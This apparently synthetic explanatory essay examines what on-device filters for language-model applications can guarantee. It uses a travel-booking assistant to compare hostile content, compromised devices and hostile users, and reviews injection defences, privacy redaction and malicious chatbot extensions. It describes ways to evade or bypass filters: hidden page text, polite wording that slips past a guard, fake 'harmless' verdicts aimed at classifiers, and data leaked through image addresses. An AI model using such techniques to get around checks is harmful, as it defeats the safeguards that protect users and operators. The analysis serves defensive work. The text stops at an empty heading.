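# What client-side filters for language-model applications can guarantee when the attacker controls the device

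## What a client-side filter is and what control of execution means

A client-side filter is a check that runs in the user's browser or on the user's device and accepts or rejects what goes into or comes out of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a filter may stop a credit card number from leaving the device or reject requests that the application's owner does not want to serve. The filter runs on a machine that belongs to the user, not to the people who wrote the filter. It can do real good if the user wants it to work, but a user who wants to defeat it controls the machine it runs on.

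A language-model application involves a user, a client, an operator, a model and outside content. The user types requests. The client is the software on the user's device, which may be a web page, a phone app or a browser extension. A browser extension is a small program that the user adds to the browser and that can read and change the pages the browser shows. The operator offers the application, is responsible for its cost and use, and runs a server that receives requests from many clients. The model may run on that server or on the user's device. Outside content is everything the model reads that neither the user nor the operator wrote, such as web pages, e-mails and reviews.

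For example, a travel-booking assistant might be a browser extension. A traveller opens a few hotel sites and asks for a room near the station under 150 euros. The extension sends the request and the text of the open pages to the operator's server, where a large model plans the next step and returns it. The extension also includes a small filter that runs on the traveller's laptop. The filter checks each request for passport and card numbers, and for topics unrelated to travel, since the operator pays for every answer. It checks the hotel pages for prompt injection, which is when a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from the user. It also checks the model's reply before the extension clicks on anything.

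### Where the filter sits, and why on the client

Those checks run on the prompt before the model receives it, on fetched content, and on the model's output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a library of such filters, calls them input, retrieval and output rails. It also lists rails for steering a conversation and for checking the actions a model asks software to take. Input and output rails are the most common. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (user inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), also describes filters that monitor the model's internal workings while it processes a request. A client can run this kind of filter only if the model is on the client too.

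A filter's position limits what it can do. A check on the prompt has no access to the answer, and *SoK* notes that such checks can struggle with requests that look benign and hide their purpose. A check on the output can examine the answer, but if it runs on the client, the forbidden text is already on the user's device by the time the filter rejects it. An honest user loses nothing by this, but a hostile user, one who wants to defeat the filter, already has the text they wanted.

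Privacy is the best reason for accepting such limits. If the filter that looks for card numbers runs on the operator's server, the operator receives the card number before the filter finds it. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) describes a prototype that avoids this by having a small local model strip personal data from a query before the query goes to a large model in the cloud. Baheux and Klepper (2024), in *Built-in AI*, make the same case for Google's Chrome browser, and add that local processing lets a service offer AI features alongside end-to-end encryption, which prevents the operator from reading users' messages. Even with local processing, cside warns in *On-Device Inference Is Coming for Your Security Stack* (2026), crash reports, diagnostic logs and usage statistics can carry fragments of private text off the device. cside sells browser monitoring, so it has an interest in raising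 this concern, but a developer can check the claim by reading what the application sends off the device.

Filtering on the device also avoids network delay. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts that delay at 100 to 300 milliseconds for a cloud filter, against a target of under 100 for a real-time application. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, report about 0.02 milliseconds for a local check that catches invisible text on a web page. That check examines font size, opacity and position, which is much simpler than working out what a sentence is meant to do.

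Running a filter on the user's device can also save the developer money. Google (2026) advertises on-device models to web developers as having no cloud bill, since the users' machines do the computing. *NeuroFilter* (2026) adds that input filters in particular can stop an attack before the main model uses any computation on a reply. Google also lists offline use as a benefit, but it matters little for the travel assistant, because without a connection the traveller cannot reach the model and there is nothing to filter. Offline use matters when the model is on the device as well.

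Browser makers have made client-side filters easier to build. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) documents how extensions (from Chrome version 138) and ordinary web pages (from version 148) can call Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome downloads to the device. It suggests custom content filters as one use. Google says Yahoo! Japan already moderates comments this way, and Trip.com uses Chrome's built-in models to guide shoppers through flight options. But the device needs 22 gigabytes of free disk space and either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or a processor with four cores and 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and Android phones and iPhones are not supported. In *When to choose client-side AI*, Nalpas, Baheux and Klepper (2024) acknowledge that client-side models are inherently smaller than those on servers and cannot replace them, so the travel assistant's filter will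 usually be much less capable than the model behind the assistant.

### Control of execution

Control of execution is the power to read, change, skip, pause or rerun a program on the machine where it runs. A computer's owner ordinarily has all of these powers. SitePoint, a publisher for web developers, describes what changes when a model moves from a server into the browser. On the server, the operator keeps the model's files and standing instructions, and users reach the model only through a narrow interface. Once the model is in the browser, anyone can inspect those files and instructions with the browser's built-in developer tools or read the files from its cache, so any protection that depended on hiding something from the user is lost.

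Three kinds of attack follow, and it pays to keep them apart.

- Bypass: the filter does not run, or the application ignores its verdict. A user alters the travel extension so that a rejected request goes to the server anyway.
- Evasion: the filter runs as designed and accepts something it should reject. A user who wants a school essay asks for it as a page from a travel diary, and the filter lets it through as a travel request.
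- Extraction: somebody copies the filter's rules or weights, or the model's, out of the application. (Weights are the numbers that training sets and that make a model what it is.) A user finds the filter's file in the browser's storage and saves a copy elsewhere.

Evasion is an old concern in machine learning. SecurityWeek's report on an earlier edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks gives the example of confusing lane markings that mislead a self-driving car. The current edition, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. At one level of knowledge, called oracle access, an attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the code. With white-box access, the attacker has the program and its weights and can study how they work. A filter on a server gives the public oracle access at most, but anyone who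 installs a client-side filter can get white-box access to it.

Each power in the definition supports one of the attacks. Reading allows extraction. Rerunning helps with evasion, because a user can try different wordings on their own laptop until the filter accepts one. Skipping is the simplest form of bypass. Pausing allows a subtler form, in which the user replaces the text after the filter approves it but before the extension sends it.

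A defense against one attack does not carry over to the others. Training the filter on more examples may make evasion harder, but it does not prevent bypass. Encrypting the weights may slow down extraction, but a user can skip the filter without having its weights. Much work on filter accuracy therefore does not help against a hostile user, who can choose the easiest attack.

### What a trustworthy check needs

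*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements for a dependable check. The report was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data they have no right to. Anderson's panel found that commercial systems could not cope with such a user because their designers had assumed a benign setting and built controls to contain accidents. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

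A reference monitor must meet three conditions: the system must always invoke it, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson argued that any program allowed to run with the checks suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamperproof and verifiable. The GCOS III operating system failed this requirement. Most of it ran with memory checks switched off, and treating the whole system as the monitor did not help because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify.

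On a hostile user's laptop, the travel filter fails the first two conditions because the user decides whether the extension calls the filter and what the filter's code contains. Verifying a filter can be difficult wherever it runs. A rule that blocks anything shaped like a card number fits on half a page, so a programmer can check it by hand. A learned filter can't be checked this way. Gemini Nano, which Lan and Kaul build into their prototype, has 3.25 billion weights, and nobody can test its output on every sentence a person might write. Moving such a filter to the server ensures that it runs and that users cannot alter it, but it could still accept a sentence it should block.

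Anderson also said that the concept assumes positive identification of users, protected communications, and physical security for the machine and its terminals. The operator cannot physically secure a user's laptop against that user.

The modern name for the resulting mistake is client-side enforcement of server-side security. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration, defines it as a server relying on the client to carry out a mechanism intended to protect the server. In MITRE's example, a client asks the server to check a user's password and, only if the check succeeds, sends a command to change an address. The server treats the command's arrival as proof that the check took place, so an attacker can remove the password step from the client and send the command alone. The flaw is common enough in ordinary software that GCVE's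 *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 285 cases, including a website plugin for prize draws that let the visitor's browser specify which prize the visitor had won.

MITRE advises repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. The client-side checks still give people quick feedback on honest mistakes and reduce the server's work, though MITRE thinks this saving is typically small. It could be larger with language models, since every request stopped on the device saves a run of an expensive model. Client-side checks can also help detect attacks. If the server receives a request that the genuine extension would have rejected, the operator has reason to suspect that somebody has altered the extension.

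### Guarantees and costs

A guarantee is a statement that holds against every attack by someone with specified powers, as long as specified assumptions are true. For example, a filter could guarantee that no request containing sixteen digits in a row leaves the device while the extension's code runs unaltered. This guarantee is narrow, and a programmer can verify it.

A defence that doesn't prevent an attack may still make it take more time, skill or money. *Protection of Information*, a summary of classic design principles, lists this under "work factor", the idea that a defence need only make breaking in hard enough to deter intruders. That is a respectable aim, and makers of safes rate their products by how long a burglar with tools would need. But unlike a burglar who opens a safe, the first person to break into software can give the result away. Once somebody publishes an altered copy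 of the travel extension, the next hostile user only has to download it.

A good test score belongs in neither category. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to find its flaws. If such a team fails, we can conclude only that the system's security is unknown. Similarly, if a filter stops 99 percent of the attacks in a test set, that figure is useful, but it describes only those attacks, and a real attacker can choose one outside the set.

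### Four situations

CWE-602 concerns mechanisms that protect a server. It does not cover a filter that protects a traveller from a deceptive hotel page, even if the code is identical. Whether a client-side filter makes sense therefore depends on who attacks, who controls execution and who needs protection. The table shows all three for the travel assistant.

| Situation | Who controls execution of the filter | Who controls execution of the model | Who needs protection |
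|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content, honest user | The honest user | The operator | The user |
| Attacker's code on an honest user's device | The user and the attacker, in shares that depend on the attacker's privileges | The operator | The user |
| Hostile user, model on a server | The hostile user | The operator | The operator, and people whom misuse could harm |
| Hostile user, model on the device | The hostile user | The hostile user | The model's owner, and people whom misuse could harm |

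Suppose a hotel's owner hides a line on the booking page that tells the assistant to pick the most expensive suite. The owner controls the page but runs nothing on the traveller's laptop, so they can try to evade the filter but cannot bypass it. Lan and Kaul explicitly assume that the browser, the operating system and the extension's code are trusted, and that the attacker controls a web page but cannot run programs on the device. Chrome's own scam detection, which uses a local model, also serves an honest user. TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* reports that Google has added a switch for disabling that model to an experimental version of the browser. Offering the switch is reasonable because the filter serves the user, whereas it would defeat the purpose of a filter directed against them.

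Control of execution is less clear when an honest traveller's laptop is compromised. A second, malicious extension may run beside the travel assistant, or a compromised script may have entered a page; cside names both as routes to a local model. The user still wants the filter to work but no longer has sole control of execution. How much control the attacker has depends on where the attacker's code runs, since a script confined to one page can do much less than a program with administrator rights. However, SitePoint warns that a monitor running inside a page offers only best-effort protection, because any script with access to the page can disconnect it.

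A hostile traveller might want free essays at the operator's expense, or something worse. Because they control the laptop, they decide whether the filter runs, and the operator decides only what the server does with the data it receives. This is a clear case of CWE-602, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security". The operator can still repeat the check on its own server.

The operator loses that last resource if, to save on computing, it ships the large model to the device along with the filter. The hostile user then controls execution of both, and no request has to reach the operator.

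One application can be in several of these situations at once, because thousands of people install the same extension and the operator does not know which of them are hostile. A claim such as "the assistant has an on-device safety filter" means little unless it is clear whom the filter protects and from whom.

### Two meanings of protecting the model

"Protecting the model" can mean keeping its weights secret or keeping it from producing forbidden output. Anthropic treats these as separate jobs. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists both aims: making the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and preventing outsiders from illicitly obtaining the weights. The 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company has since rewritten, set a different test for each: misuse safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts, and the weights had to be highly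 protected against theft by non-state attackers.

Keeping a model's weights secret and making the model refuse certain requests are separate goals, and either can fail without the other. A user may get a forbidden answer from a model whose weights remain secret on a well-run server. A company that publishes a model's weights has given up secrecy but may still want the model to refuse certain requests.

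The travel assistant's filter can affect the large model's output only while the filter is running. The server keeps the model's weights secret. If the operator moves the large model onto the device, keeping the weights secret and controlling the output are no longer separate problems, because a user who can copy and change the weights can also change what the model refuses. The filter also has weights, which may be worth little on the market but are useful to anyone searching for a sentence that the filter will accept.

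## Protecting an honest user from hostile content and accidental disclosure

Client-side filters work best when the user wants the filter to run and the attacker can only write text that the user's assistant will read. The hotel owner who hides an instruction on a booking page is such an attacker, and so is someone who e-mails the traveller a message for the assistant to summarise. Neither controls the traveller's laptop, so a client-side filter can meet two of Anderson's three conditions for a dependable check: the extension can run the filter on every page, and the browser keeps a page's text separate from the extension's code. The attacker therefore has to write text that the filter misses. They can install the extension at home to test their attempts, but they can't stop the traveller's copy from running.

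Running this filter on the device has two advantages besides privacy and speed. The browser works out how each piece of text will look on the screen, so a local program can compare what the traveller sees with the text about to be sent to the model. A filter on a server usually lacks this information. The assistant also acts through the traveller's own browser, so a local program can still block a harmful request after an injection has succeeded.

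### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul use both advantages in the Cognitive Firewall, a prototype that combines a Chrome extension with a model in the cloud. They trust the browser, the operating system and the extension's code, and they assume that the model's provider is not malicious. They do not trust the model's judgement, because text on a web page can influence it. Their attacker can write a page's structure, styling and text but cannot run programs on the device, read its memory or change the extension's stored data.

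The extension first checks for hidden text on the device by reading the style that the browser has computed for each element on the page. It blocks the page if it finds text that is less than 10 percent opaque, has a font size near zero or sits outside the visible area. It makes exceptions for screen-reader labels and for text that the user could reach by scrolling. If the hotel owner wrote the line about the expensive suite in invisible letters, the extension blocks the page and the assistant never reads the line.

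If the page passes, its text goes to a larger model in the cloud (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, in the experiments). Before planning anything, this model has standing instructions to look for signs of manipulation, such as text that claims to cancel earlier instructions, assigns the model a new role or invents an emergency. It should catch a hotel page that openly tells the assistant to ignore the traveller's budget. If the model finds nothing wrong, it returns a plan that names the web requests the assistant should make.

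The last check, a guard, runs on the device again and doesn't use a model. It compares each request with a list of allowed addresses and with the types of request that suit the task. A GET request normally fetches a page, while a POST or DELETE request can change something on the server. If the traveller asked only for a comparison of hotels, the guard rejects a POST request even if the hotel's address is on the list.

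Lan and Kaul tested this on 1,000 samples: 322 harmless tasks, 240 attacks with hidden text, 250 that tried to talk the model out of its instructions and 188 that asked for a harmful action. Six of the 678 attacks (0.88 percent) got past all three checks. In those six, the allowed list permitted every action, but the sequence caused harm. Without the guard, which is code that doesn't try to understand language, 39.2 percent of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection comes from it. The system also blocked 1.7 percent of harmless tasks. Lan and Kaul report a 100 percent attack success rate with all checks off, which suggests that they counted every unblocked attack as a success, whether or not a model would have obeyed it.

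The paper is inconsistent about what its headline figure measures. According to the abstract, local checks alone miss 86.9 percent of semantic attacks, which work through what the text says. Elsewhere the paper describes the other 13.1 percent as a share of the samples, of the dataset or of visual threats. None of these descriptions fits the counts. The hidden-text check stopped 89 inputs, which is 13.1 percent of the 678 attacks of every kind and 8.9 percent of all 1,000 samples. The 86.9 percent is therefore the share of all attacks that this check did not stop.

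So the 86.9 percent is not a detection rate for semantic attacks. Even if all 89 blocked inputs contained hidden text, the check caught only 37 percent of the 240 attacks it was meant to catch. Lan and Kaul don't explain why it missed the other 151. Part of the reason may be that some of their attacks hid text behind other parts of the page, while the prototype's rules concentrate on opacity and font size.

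The published algorithm also has Gemini Nano judge the page's text on the device. But the paper gives the local check's average time as 0.02 milliseconds in one place and 0.06 in another, both far too short for a language model of that size to read anything, so the result probably describes the style rules alone. It also excludes the guard, another part that runs on the device. Lan and Kaul never tested the hidden-text check and the guard together without the cloud model, so we do not know how well a purely local version would do.

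The evaluation included an attacker who knew the design and made 300 attempts using three strategies: breaking an instruction into tiny fragments, wrapping it in polite business language, and sending data to an address on the allowed list. The hidden-text check stopped none of the attempts. The cloud model and the guard stopped all but two, for an overall success rate of 0.67 percent. Both successes used polite business language, which succeeded 2 percent of the time. A real attacker would not divide attempts evenly among the three strategies, so that 2 percent rate matters more than the average. With about 100 trials of that strategy, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent.

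In the attacks that succeeded, the polite wording led the system to treat the task as one that allowed changes, so the guard let the harmful request through. The guard's code worked correctly, but a model chose which permissions the guard would enforce, and the attacker's text had influenced that model.

### Prismata

In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) try to keep the attacker's text out of such decisions. Their system, from the University of California, Berkeley, sits between a browser and an assistant that clicks and types on web pages. This is difficult because a command such as "click element 101" does not show what the click will do. It might book a room, post a public comment or reset a password. A program has to read the page to find out, and an attacker may have written part of it.

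Prismata relies on the structure of web pages. A page is a tree of nested boxes, with buttons and links near the ends of the branches. For each button, a language model receives only the user's task and the chain of boxes leading from the top of the page to that button, and decides whether the task calls for the button. A hostile review elsewhere on the page is not part of the chain, so it cannot affect the decision.

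The chain sometimes contains the attacker's text, so Prismata also labels each box by who wrote its contents, which may be the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works from the outside in and fixes each box's label before showing the labelling model what is inside. If a box has the heading "Reviews", Prismata marks everything in it as user content before the model reads any reviews. An inner box can never be trusted more than the box around it. The button gets the lower of two permission levels, one from the decision about the task and one from the label.

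Ordinary code then enforces the result. It removes content that the task doesn't need and leaves necessary content readable but not clickable. For example, an assistant helping a traveller find a well-reviewed hotel can read the reviews but can't click on them. The code rejects any click the assistant doesn't have permission to make. Villa and Tan base this on Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security, which stops less trusted data from influencing more trusted data.

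The argument fails if the attacker's text is in the chain leading to a button and no heading or similar clue comes before it. Villa and Tan measured how often this happens in 5,664 saved web pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 pieces had something clickable inside, and 94 of those, about 0.1 percent of all the pieces, had no clue before them. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site. Language models did much of the annotation, so the count includes their mistakes. The count also reflects how often the flaw occurs across web pages, but an attacker can search for a site that has it.

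Villa and Tan then ran an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites, and showed it three kinds of deceptive pop-up. An attack succeeded if the assistant interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking a link. Prismata cut the average success rate of the attacks from 85.5 percent to 0.7 percent. Two of the pop-ups never worked against it, and the third, which offered a tempting shortcut, worked 2.1 percent of the time. Under attack, the assistant completed 23.0 percent of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5 percent without it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the completion rate from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, so the assistant failed about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have finished.

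We can't fairly rank Prismata's 0.7 percent against the Cognitive Firewall's 0.88 percent. The attacks are different, and Villa and Tan recorded what an assistant did, whereas Lan and Kaul appear to have counted what their checks let through. Prismata's advantage is that, for most buttons on most pages, we can explain why the attacker's words had no influence on the permission.

The system is only partly client-side, though. Its enforcement code can run on the user's machine, but labelling needs many language-model calls, and with a cloud model those calls send parts of the page off the device. The labelling calls raised the estimated model cost of a twenty-task test from $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels.

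### Deterministic and statistical protection

Both systems combine deterministic and statistical protections. A deterministic protection is a fixed rule in ordinary code, and its guarantee holds for every input as long as the code runs and its assumptions are true. A statistical protection, such as a classifier that catches most injections, has a success rate measured on a sample.

Suppose a guard ensures that the travel assistant can send requests only to the operator's server and the three hotel sites that the traveller opened. Then an injection on a hotel page, however it is worded, cannot make the assistant send a passport number to any other address.

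But this is true only if every request passes through the guard, as Anderson's first condition requires. Lan and Kaul's guard wraps fetch and XMLHttpRequest, two browser functions that programs use to send requests. Browsers also send requests in other ways, for example when they load an image. The paper's own example of data theft puts the stolen data in the address of an image, and wrapping those two functions would not stop the browser from loading the image.

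Even a complete guard can let harmful requests through. The hotel owner's site is on the list because the traveller may want to book there, so the guard would allow the assistant to send the passport number to the hotel owner, who wrote the injection. Restricting the assistant to GET requests gives limited protection, since a GET request can carry data in its address. Lan and Kaul's policy therefore also rejects GET requests with added data when the task is only to look something up. Once the traveller wants to book, however, the assistant must be able to send personal details to the hotel. And if the injection only asks for the most expensive suite, the guard won't stop the assistant from booking it, because the booking is a permitted type of request to a permitted address.

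Prismata has a similar limit. Villa and Tan exclude attacks that need no more privileges than the task itself. If the traveller asks for the hotel with the best reviews, the assistant has to read the reviews, and a fake review can lead it to book a hotel without pressing a forbidden button.

A classifier could recognise the line about the suite because it classifies text by its purpose. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train two classifiers, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, to inspect both a page's code and a screenshot of it. On five test sets, both caught at least 99.6 percent of the injections, and they raised false alarms on about 0.25 percent of steps in harmless browsing. These are excellent results, but the speed tests used a data-centre graphics processor, so they give little indication of how fast the classifiers would run on a traveller's laptop.

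The same paper shows that such numbers depend heavily on what the attacker tries. An injection can target the classifier as well as the assistant, for instance by including a fake verdict that the page is harmless. Before the larger classifier was trained on examples of this trick, its detection rate on one test set fell to 17 percent. After training, the rate was 100 percent, even though the test used different wording from the training examples. However, this kind of training can't include tricks that attackers have not invented yet.

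Cao and colleagues also used an attack program that revises its text after each failure, on tasks quite unlike web browsing. It succeeded in about 3 percent of cases against their classifiers and in 92 percent against Prompt Guard, an earlier classifier from Meta. The hotel owner can keep trying, and if each new wording had an independent 3 percent chance, 23 wordings would give the owner an even chance of at least one success. Every traveller with the same version of the filter also has the same classifier, so a wording that evades it once will probably evade it on thousands of laptops.

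It makes sense to use both a classifier and a fixed rule, so that the rule limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. Google does this in Chrome's browsing assistant, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). A classifier checks every page for injections, and a separate model reviews each planned action without reading the page. A fixed rule restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, so that an injection cannot send data out inside an invented address. Google also designed a limit on which sites the assistant may read and which it may act on, but the first release had a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the assistant could do both.

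Chrome also uses a fixed list to determine when the assistant must ask the user's permission to open a banking or medical site, and the assistant is supposed to ask before making a purchase or sending a message. This defence works only with an honest user, but it covers the case that the address list cannot, because the traveller can refuse after seeing the price of the suite on a confirmation screen. The traveller has to read the screen, though, and people read confirmation screens less carefully the more often they see them.

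Chrome's scam detection protects people rather than AI assistants. Parker says the browser uses an on-device model to look for more traditional scams, alongside its long-standing warnings about dangerous sites. A user who turns that model off loses some protection against scams but doesn't expose anyone else to an attack.

### Removing private data before a prompt leaves the device

A traveller can also disclose private data without an attacker, for example by pasting a whole booking confirmation that contains a passport number into the assistant to get help with one line. Filtering out such data is easier than filtering injections in one respect, because nobody has chosen the text to defeat the filter. A detection rate measured on ordinary text is therefore a fair estimate of the rate in use, as long as the test text resembles what travellers paste.

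*Casper* (Chong, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early client-side filter, a ChatGPT browser extension built for honest users on uncompromised devices. The extension had three layers. Fixed rules removed keywords and patterns, including any that the user had added, such as their own name. A small model then found names of people, places and organisations. Finally, a language model running in the browser warned about sensitive topics, because a prompt can reveal a pregnancy through symptoms and a week number without using the word. The extension replaced private details with dummy values before sending the prompt and put the real ones back into the reply.

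On 4,000 synthetic prompts, Chong and colleagues reported 98.5 percent accuracy for personal details and 89.9 percent for sensitive topics. Accuracy counts correct decisions about harmless text as well as private text. Recall, the share of private items that the filter finds, is more useful for a privacy filter. Precision is the share of flagged items that are private.

*SurrogateShield* (2026), a more recent system of the same type, reports a score of 97.4 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Fixed patterns alone reached 65.1 percent, a model that recognises names added 31.5 points, and a local language model added less than one point more. Realistic substitutes scored 94.9 percent on an automatic measure of preserved meaning, compared with 81.6 percent for blanks.

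OpenAI has released a model for this job, Privacy Filter. It has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million for each word or piece of a word, so it can run in a browser or on a laptop, according to de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It labels eight kinds of private text, including names, addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI reports 98.0 percent recall on PII-Masking-300k, a public set of synthetic examples. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model independently and found much lower figures. In the table, the PII-Masking-300k row is OpenAI's and the others are Uppala's.

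| Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 98% | 94% |
| AI4Privacy, synthetic personal data | 85% | 86% |
| Customer support, English | 84% | 46% |
| Medical, synthetic | 82% | 32% |
| Legal, synthetic | 81% | 31% |
| Financial, English | 49% | 64% |

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Uppala counted a detection only if it began and ended at exactly the right character, so a filter that masked an address plus one extra comma would get no credit despite protecting the address. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the low recall on financial text, where Uppala found that the model missed details such as employers' names in running prose. On a separate test of people's names, the model almost completely failed on Persian and Ukrainian text. It did better on English names but still scored only 0.40 out of 1 on the combined measure.

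A small difference in recall matters when a prompt contains several private items. Suppose the booking confirmation contains a name, a date of birth, a phone number, an e-mail address and a passport number, and the filter's mistakes are independent. The chance that the filter misses at least one item is about 10 percent with 98 percent recall and about 56 percent with 85 percent recall.

Passport and card numbers matter most for the travel assistant, and their regular form makes them easier to find than names. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several detectors at a setting that produces very few false alarms on ordinary chat. Under the paper's labels, its own detector found 98.6 percent of card numbers and 98.5 percent of passport numbers, but the passport figure was 88.1 percent under the labels that came with the test data. Recall therefore depends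 on how the data is labelled, even for something as well defined as a passport number.

A fixed rule can do better within its narrow scope. A rule that blocks sixteen digits in a row catches every sixteen-digit card number typed without breaks, but it misses American Express numbers, which have fifteen digits, and any card number that the traveller types with spaces. The programmer can add rules for both, though each addition that widens the guarantee also makes the rules a little harder to verify.

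*PAAC* (2026) describes a system in which a local language model proposes which words are private, and ordinary code records them in a list and replaces them every time they appear. The model can overlook a passport number, but once the number is on the list, the code replaces it in every later message, whatever the model outputs. The system fills the list from the user's first request before it reads any outside content, so a hostile web page cannot keep those items off the list.

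Placeholders also help against injections. If the cloud model plans the booking with a placeholder and the extension fills in the real passport number on the laptop, no injection can make the model reveal the number, because the model never received it. Chrome's assistant can similarly use passwords to sign in with the user's permission but cannot read them directly. An injection could still get the extension to type the number into the wrong form, so the assistant also needs the guard.

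Redaction makes an application less useful when it removes too much. On medical text, Privacy Filter had a precision of 32 percent, so about two thirds of what it flagged was not private by the test's standards. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may also mask public places and organisations. A travel assistant, for example, needs to read the name of the hotel. The operator can adjust the model to flag less, but it will then miss more private data. De Bourcy and colleagues describe the filter as an aid for reducing the data that others receive, not a guarantee of anonymity, legal compliance or safety.

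No setting fully prevents inference from the text that remains. *PromptGraph* (2026), another local redaction system, assumes that the device is secure and that the cloud service follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the text it receives. It distinguishes between reconstructing a hidden value from the surrounding text and inferring a sensitive fact about the user while the value stays hidden. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that people often overestimate redaction because attackers can frequently recover sensitive information from the remaining context. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models inferred personal attributes from text with no explicit identifiers.

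For example, a traveller might ask for a quiet room with a kitchen, within walking distance of a particular cancer clinic, for six weeks. The request doesn't include the traveller's name, number or address, so even a perfect detector of personal identifiers would let it through. A filter for sensitive topics, like Casper's, could warn the traveller before the request leaves the laptop. But the assistant can't find a suitable room without the location and length of stay, so the traveller has to either disclose them or search without the assistant.

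## When an attacker can run code on an honest user's device

So far the attacker could only write text for the travel assistant to read. Suppose the traveller has also installed a free coupon finder written by the attacker. The attacker can now run code on the same laptop, so the filter's guarantees depend on trust boundaries, which the system enforces to keep programs from changing one another. If no such boundary separates the coupon finder from the filter, the attacker can skip or rewrite the filter just as a hostile user could.

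### What the browser keeps apart

Browsers run code from many untrusted sources, so they have rules for separating it. The same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another site's data, so a hostile hotel page can't read the traveller's webmail in another tab. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper on protecting passwords in browsers, notes that the policy also stops extensions from directly accessing each other's data and scripts. The coupon finder therefore can't open the travel extension and rewrite its filter.

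*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes two parts of an extension: the service worker, which runs outside any web page and holds the extension's main powers, and content scripts, which run inside the pages the user visits. According to Chrome's developer guide *Content scripts*, each content script has an "isolated world" that the page and other extensions can't access. So a hostile hotel page can't switch off a filter that runs in either part.

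But content scripts from different extensions all work on the same page. The browser stores the page as a tree of elements, which any content script with access to the page can read and change. Isolation protects a script's variables, but not the text the traveller types into a box, the hotel's description or the reply that a chatbot displays.

WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run programs compiled from languages such as C++, provides another kind of isolation. Each program works in its own block of memory and can't read anything outside it. This protects the page from the program but not the reverse, because the page's JavaScript puts data into that memory and reads the results out.

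### Extensions that read and rewrite the page

In 2025 LayerX, a browser-security company, reported that browser extensions could tamper with chatbots through the web page they share. The box where a user types a prompt is usually part of that page. According to Gispan, a researcher at LayerX, an extension can therefore read the prompt or write its own in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. LayerX's test extension sent ChatGPT a question, passed the answer to an outside server and hid what it had done. A second demonstration used the Gemini panel in Google Workspace, which can search the user's e-mail and documents. This attack worked even after the user had closed the panel.

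An extension has to declare which sites its scripts will run on, so it can do this only if it has access to the chatbot's page. Gispan's claim that any extension can do it "without any special permissions" is therefore too broad. Many extensions do have access to the page, though. Seetharam and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 300,000 extensions in which 51 percent asked for excessive access.

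LayerX sells protection against this attack, so independent evidence matters. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an extension that copied each ChatGPT prompt to their own model, which wrote an insecure version of the requested code. ChatGPT's answer stayed unchanged on the screen, but when the user pressed the copy button, the extension put the insecure version on the clipboard. Ten of 13 participants handed in code with both planted flaws. The study is small, but it shows how an attacker can replace text after a check. An output filter would have examined ChatGPT's answer, not the code the user pasted.

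Criminals already use extensions to read chats. In March 2026 Microsoft described extensions that posed as AI assistants and collected ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. They had about 900,000 installs, and Microsoft detected them in more than 20,000 business accounts. But these extensions only read conversations, and Ryu and colleagues did not change the prompts sent to ChatGPT. The evidence that an extension can alter prompts therefore comes from LayerX's demonstrations and from Chrome's documentation, which states that content scripts can change a page.

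The malicious extension can itself be a client-side filter. In December 2025 Koi, another security vendor, reported on Urban VPN Proxy, a Chrome extension with over six million users. It advertised "AI protection" that checked prompts for personal data. Since an automatic update in July 2025, it had also sent users' whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to its publisher's servers. Turning off the feature's warnings did not stop the collection. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which requires a review.

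Koi found that the extension intercepted conversations by replacing fetch and XMLHttpRequest, the browser functions that Lan and Kaul's guard also wraps. If such a script runs in the same page as the guard, it may be able to keep unwrapped copies of these functions and use them to send requests that the guard never checks, though Lan and Kaul exclude such an attacker.

Urban VPN is one of many such extensions. Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions released in the first nine months of 2025 and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones (2.8 percent). The developer of the travel assistant therefore can't assume that every other extension in the browser is harmless.

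### Agents that change their own restrictions

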